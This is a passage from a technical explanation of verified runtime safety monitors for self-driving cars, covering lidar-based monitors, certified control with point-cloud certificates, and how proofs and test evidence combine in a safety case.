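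That delay is too short, because the monitor took up to about 0.05 seconds to compute in their measurements, and real brakes also need time to engage. With the 0.3-second delay used in earlier examples, the limit drops to about 56 km/h.

In 2,400 simulations, a car drove towards a stationary vehicle from different distances and at different speeds. In a third of the runs, the vehicle was deleted from the primary system's list. Below the speed limit, the monitor did as well as a car that braked from the first instant. Above it, the monitor still prevented some crashes, but fewer than immediate braking did.

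The guarantee has three gaps besides the lidar's limits. First, it does not cover obstacles that move towards the car. Second, the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, and not the later steps that filter out false alarms, which could in principle discard a real object. Third, the monitor acts only when an object is missing from the primary system's list. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Once the primary system has detected the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it, because swerving into other traffic might be worse.

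The Tempe crash is one of four fatal crashes they cite as reasons for their work. But Uber's software had detected the woman and then misjudged her path. If she had stayed on the list of objects, this monitor would probably not have braked for her.

### Verifiable, sensitive and tolerant: choose two

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, considered a monitor with its own simplified perception and decided that it could not work for a self-driving car. They want a monitor to have three properties:

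- Verifiable: it is small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct.
- Sensitive: it prevents crashes across a wide range of ordinary conditions.
- Tolerant: it intervenes only when it needs to.

Verification severely limits a monitor's size. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which took some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. They argue that a monitor can have any two of three properties (verifiable, sensitive and tolerant) but not all three, because being both sensitive and tolerant takes sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify.

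Snow is hard for a simple monitor to handle. Snowflakes reflect laser pulses, so a lidar in a snowstorm reports many points just in front of the car. If the monitor brakes for a few close points, the car will keep stopping on an empty road. If the monitor ignores close points until they make up 10% of the total, it will miss a motorcycle that produces fewer points than that. An algorithm that can distinguish snowflakes from motorcycles would solve both problems but make the monitor much harder to verify.

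Jackson and colleagues write that a conflict among the three properties seems inevitable, but they do not prove it. Existing designs mostly fit the pattern. Jackson's group considers ordinary automatic emergency braking not sensitive enough because it may brake too late, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety hard to verify because it uses the car's full perception. The monitor in *Safe Perception* needed neural networks to reduce its false detections without missing more objects. Perception Simplex has a proof about detection, but its evidence on tolerance is one simulated drive past a vehicle in the next lane, in which the car did some extra braking.

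### Making the primary system supply the evidence

Their remedy is to leave the difficult perception to the primary system and make it justify each action. Before the car continues, the primary system must send the monitor a certificate, a package of evidence that the road is clear. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than producing it.

For lidar, the certificate is a selection of points. Each point is physical evidence that nothing stands between the sensor and the place where the laser pulse was reflected. The monitor makes three checks:

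1. Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
2. The points reach across the whole lane, from side to side and from top to bottom.
3. No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

If a certificate passes, no obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked at least one of the selected beams. The primary system can leave out points it classifies as snowflakes, as long as the remaining points are close enough together. If it wrongly leaves out the points on a fallen branch, the remaining points leave too large a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. The sensor signs its data cryptographically so that the primary system cannot alter or invent points.

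This would catch the trailer that the primary system left off its list, because no selection of real points could show a clear lane behind it. It would also work if the trailer were too dark to return any signal, because the missing points would leave a hole and the car would brake. In Perception Simplex, missing signals can instead cause a miss. However, beams that meet nothing within range also return no points, so an open road could cause false alarms.

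The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that prepares the certificate has 2,162, most of them in general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks. They also proved that the checks rule out an obstacle larger than the gaps, and used an automated theorem prover to confirm the key step for rows of up to about 100 points.

The researchers tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when confetti was falling and the path was clear. When they altered the primary system to filter out the cables as well as the confetti, the monitor rejected the certificate. These demonstrations show that the idea can work, but they don't measure the rate of misses or false alarms.

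A second monitor checked the lane lines that the primary system reported in a camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several mistakes. It also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or queuing cars hid them. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for use on the road. A third version used lidar to confirm that the lines lay on the ground, and it rejected a line of tape that the researchers had raised on a platform. The researchers have not proved either monitor correct.

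The lidar certificate leaves several gaps:

- **Thin objects.** The proof covers only obstacles that are both wide and tall enough, so a pole could fit between the points.
- **Harmless objects.** A paper bag leaves the same hole as a rock of the same size.
- **Inputs from the primary system.** The certificate includes the position of the lane, the stopping distance and the permitted gaps. A faulty primary system could get these wrong, so a real monitor would have to set or check them itself.
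- **Forged data.** The lidar experiment did not include the signatures. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a simple method.
- **New false alarms.** If a bug stops the primary system from assembling a good certificate, the car will brake on a clear road.

The approach also requires a primary system that can justify its decisions. Jackson and colleagues see this as a problem for end-to-end learned models.

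### Joining proof and test evidence

A proof links one precise statement to another, and the statements about the road at either end of the argument need different evidence. For a lidar monitor, the main claims are:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The code carries out the specified check | Proof |
| If the sensor and brakes behave as assumed, a car that passes the check will not hit a stationary obstacle above a certain size | Proof |
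| The lidar gets a signal back from dark, wet and shiny surfaces | Sensor tests |
| The brakes achieve the assumed deceleration | Track tests, and checks of tyres and road surface |
| Nearly all demands involve an obstacle of that kind | Demands from the road and from simulation |

The last claim is about how well the property tracks the event. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the property from the car's safety case rather than from the detailed software requirements. Critical software usually meets its requirements, and the mistakes are often in the requirements.

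Proving that a monitor avoids one type of error also doesn't prove that it avoids others. Engineers might prove that a monitor never raises an alarm while the property it checks holds, which rules out one kind of false alarm. But a monitor that never brakes would satisfy the same theorem, even though it would miss every situation that requires braking.

A safety case connects the proofs to the other evidence. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a chain in which each link needs its own justification, by proof where possible and otherwise by expert inspection. They compare this to a new skyscraper, which engineers show to be safe mainly by analysis because they cannot test it to destruction.

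For a monitor, engineers can put numbers on the links and add them:

miss probability ≤ P(the property gives no timely sign | demand) + P(a physical assumption fails | demand) + P(the monitor is imperfect) + P(its hardware is broken)

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the last two terms together take up 2 in 10,000, leaving 8 in 10,000 for the first two. Showing with 95% confidence that the first two stay within that share, by counting alone, takes 3,744 demands in which the property gave a timely sign and every assumption held. Testing the whole monitor would take only 2,995 demands, because that test covers every kind of miss at once.

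So the proof does not reduce the number of demands needed, but it stays valid when the company updates the primary system, as long as the monitor does not change. The evidence about demands may not stay valid after such an update. In the CARLA experiment, the monitor lost coverage when the driving network changed, although its own code stayed the same. A monitor with a complete proof of correctness could have lost just as much, because its property might not detect the new version's crashes in time.
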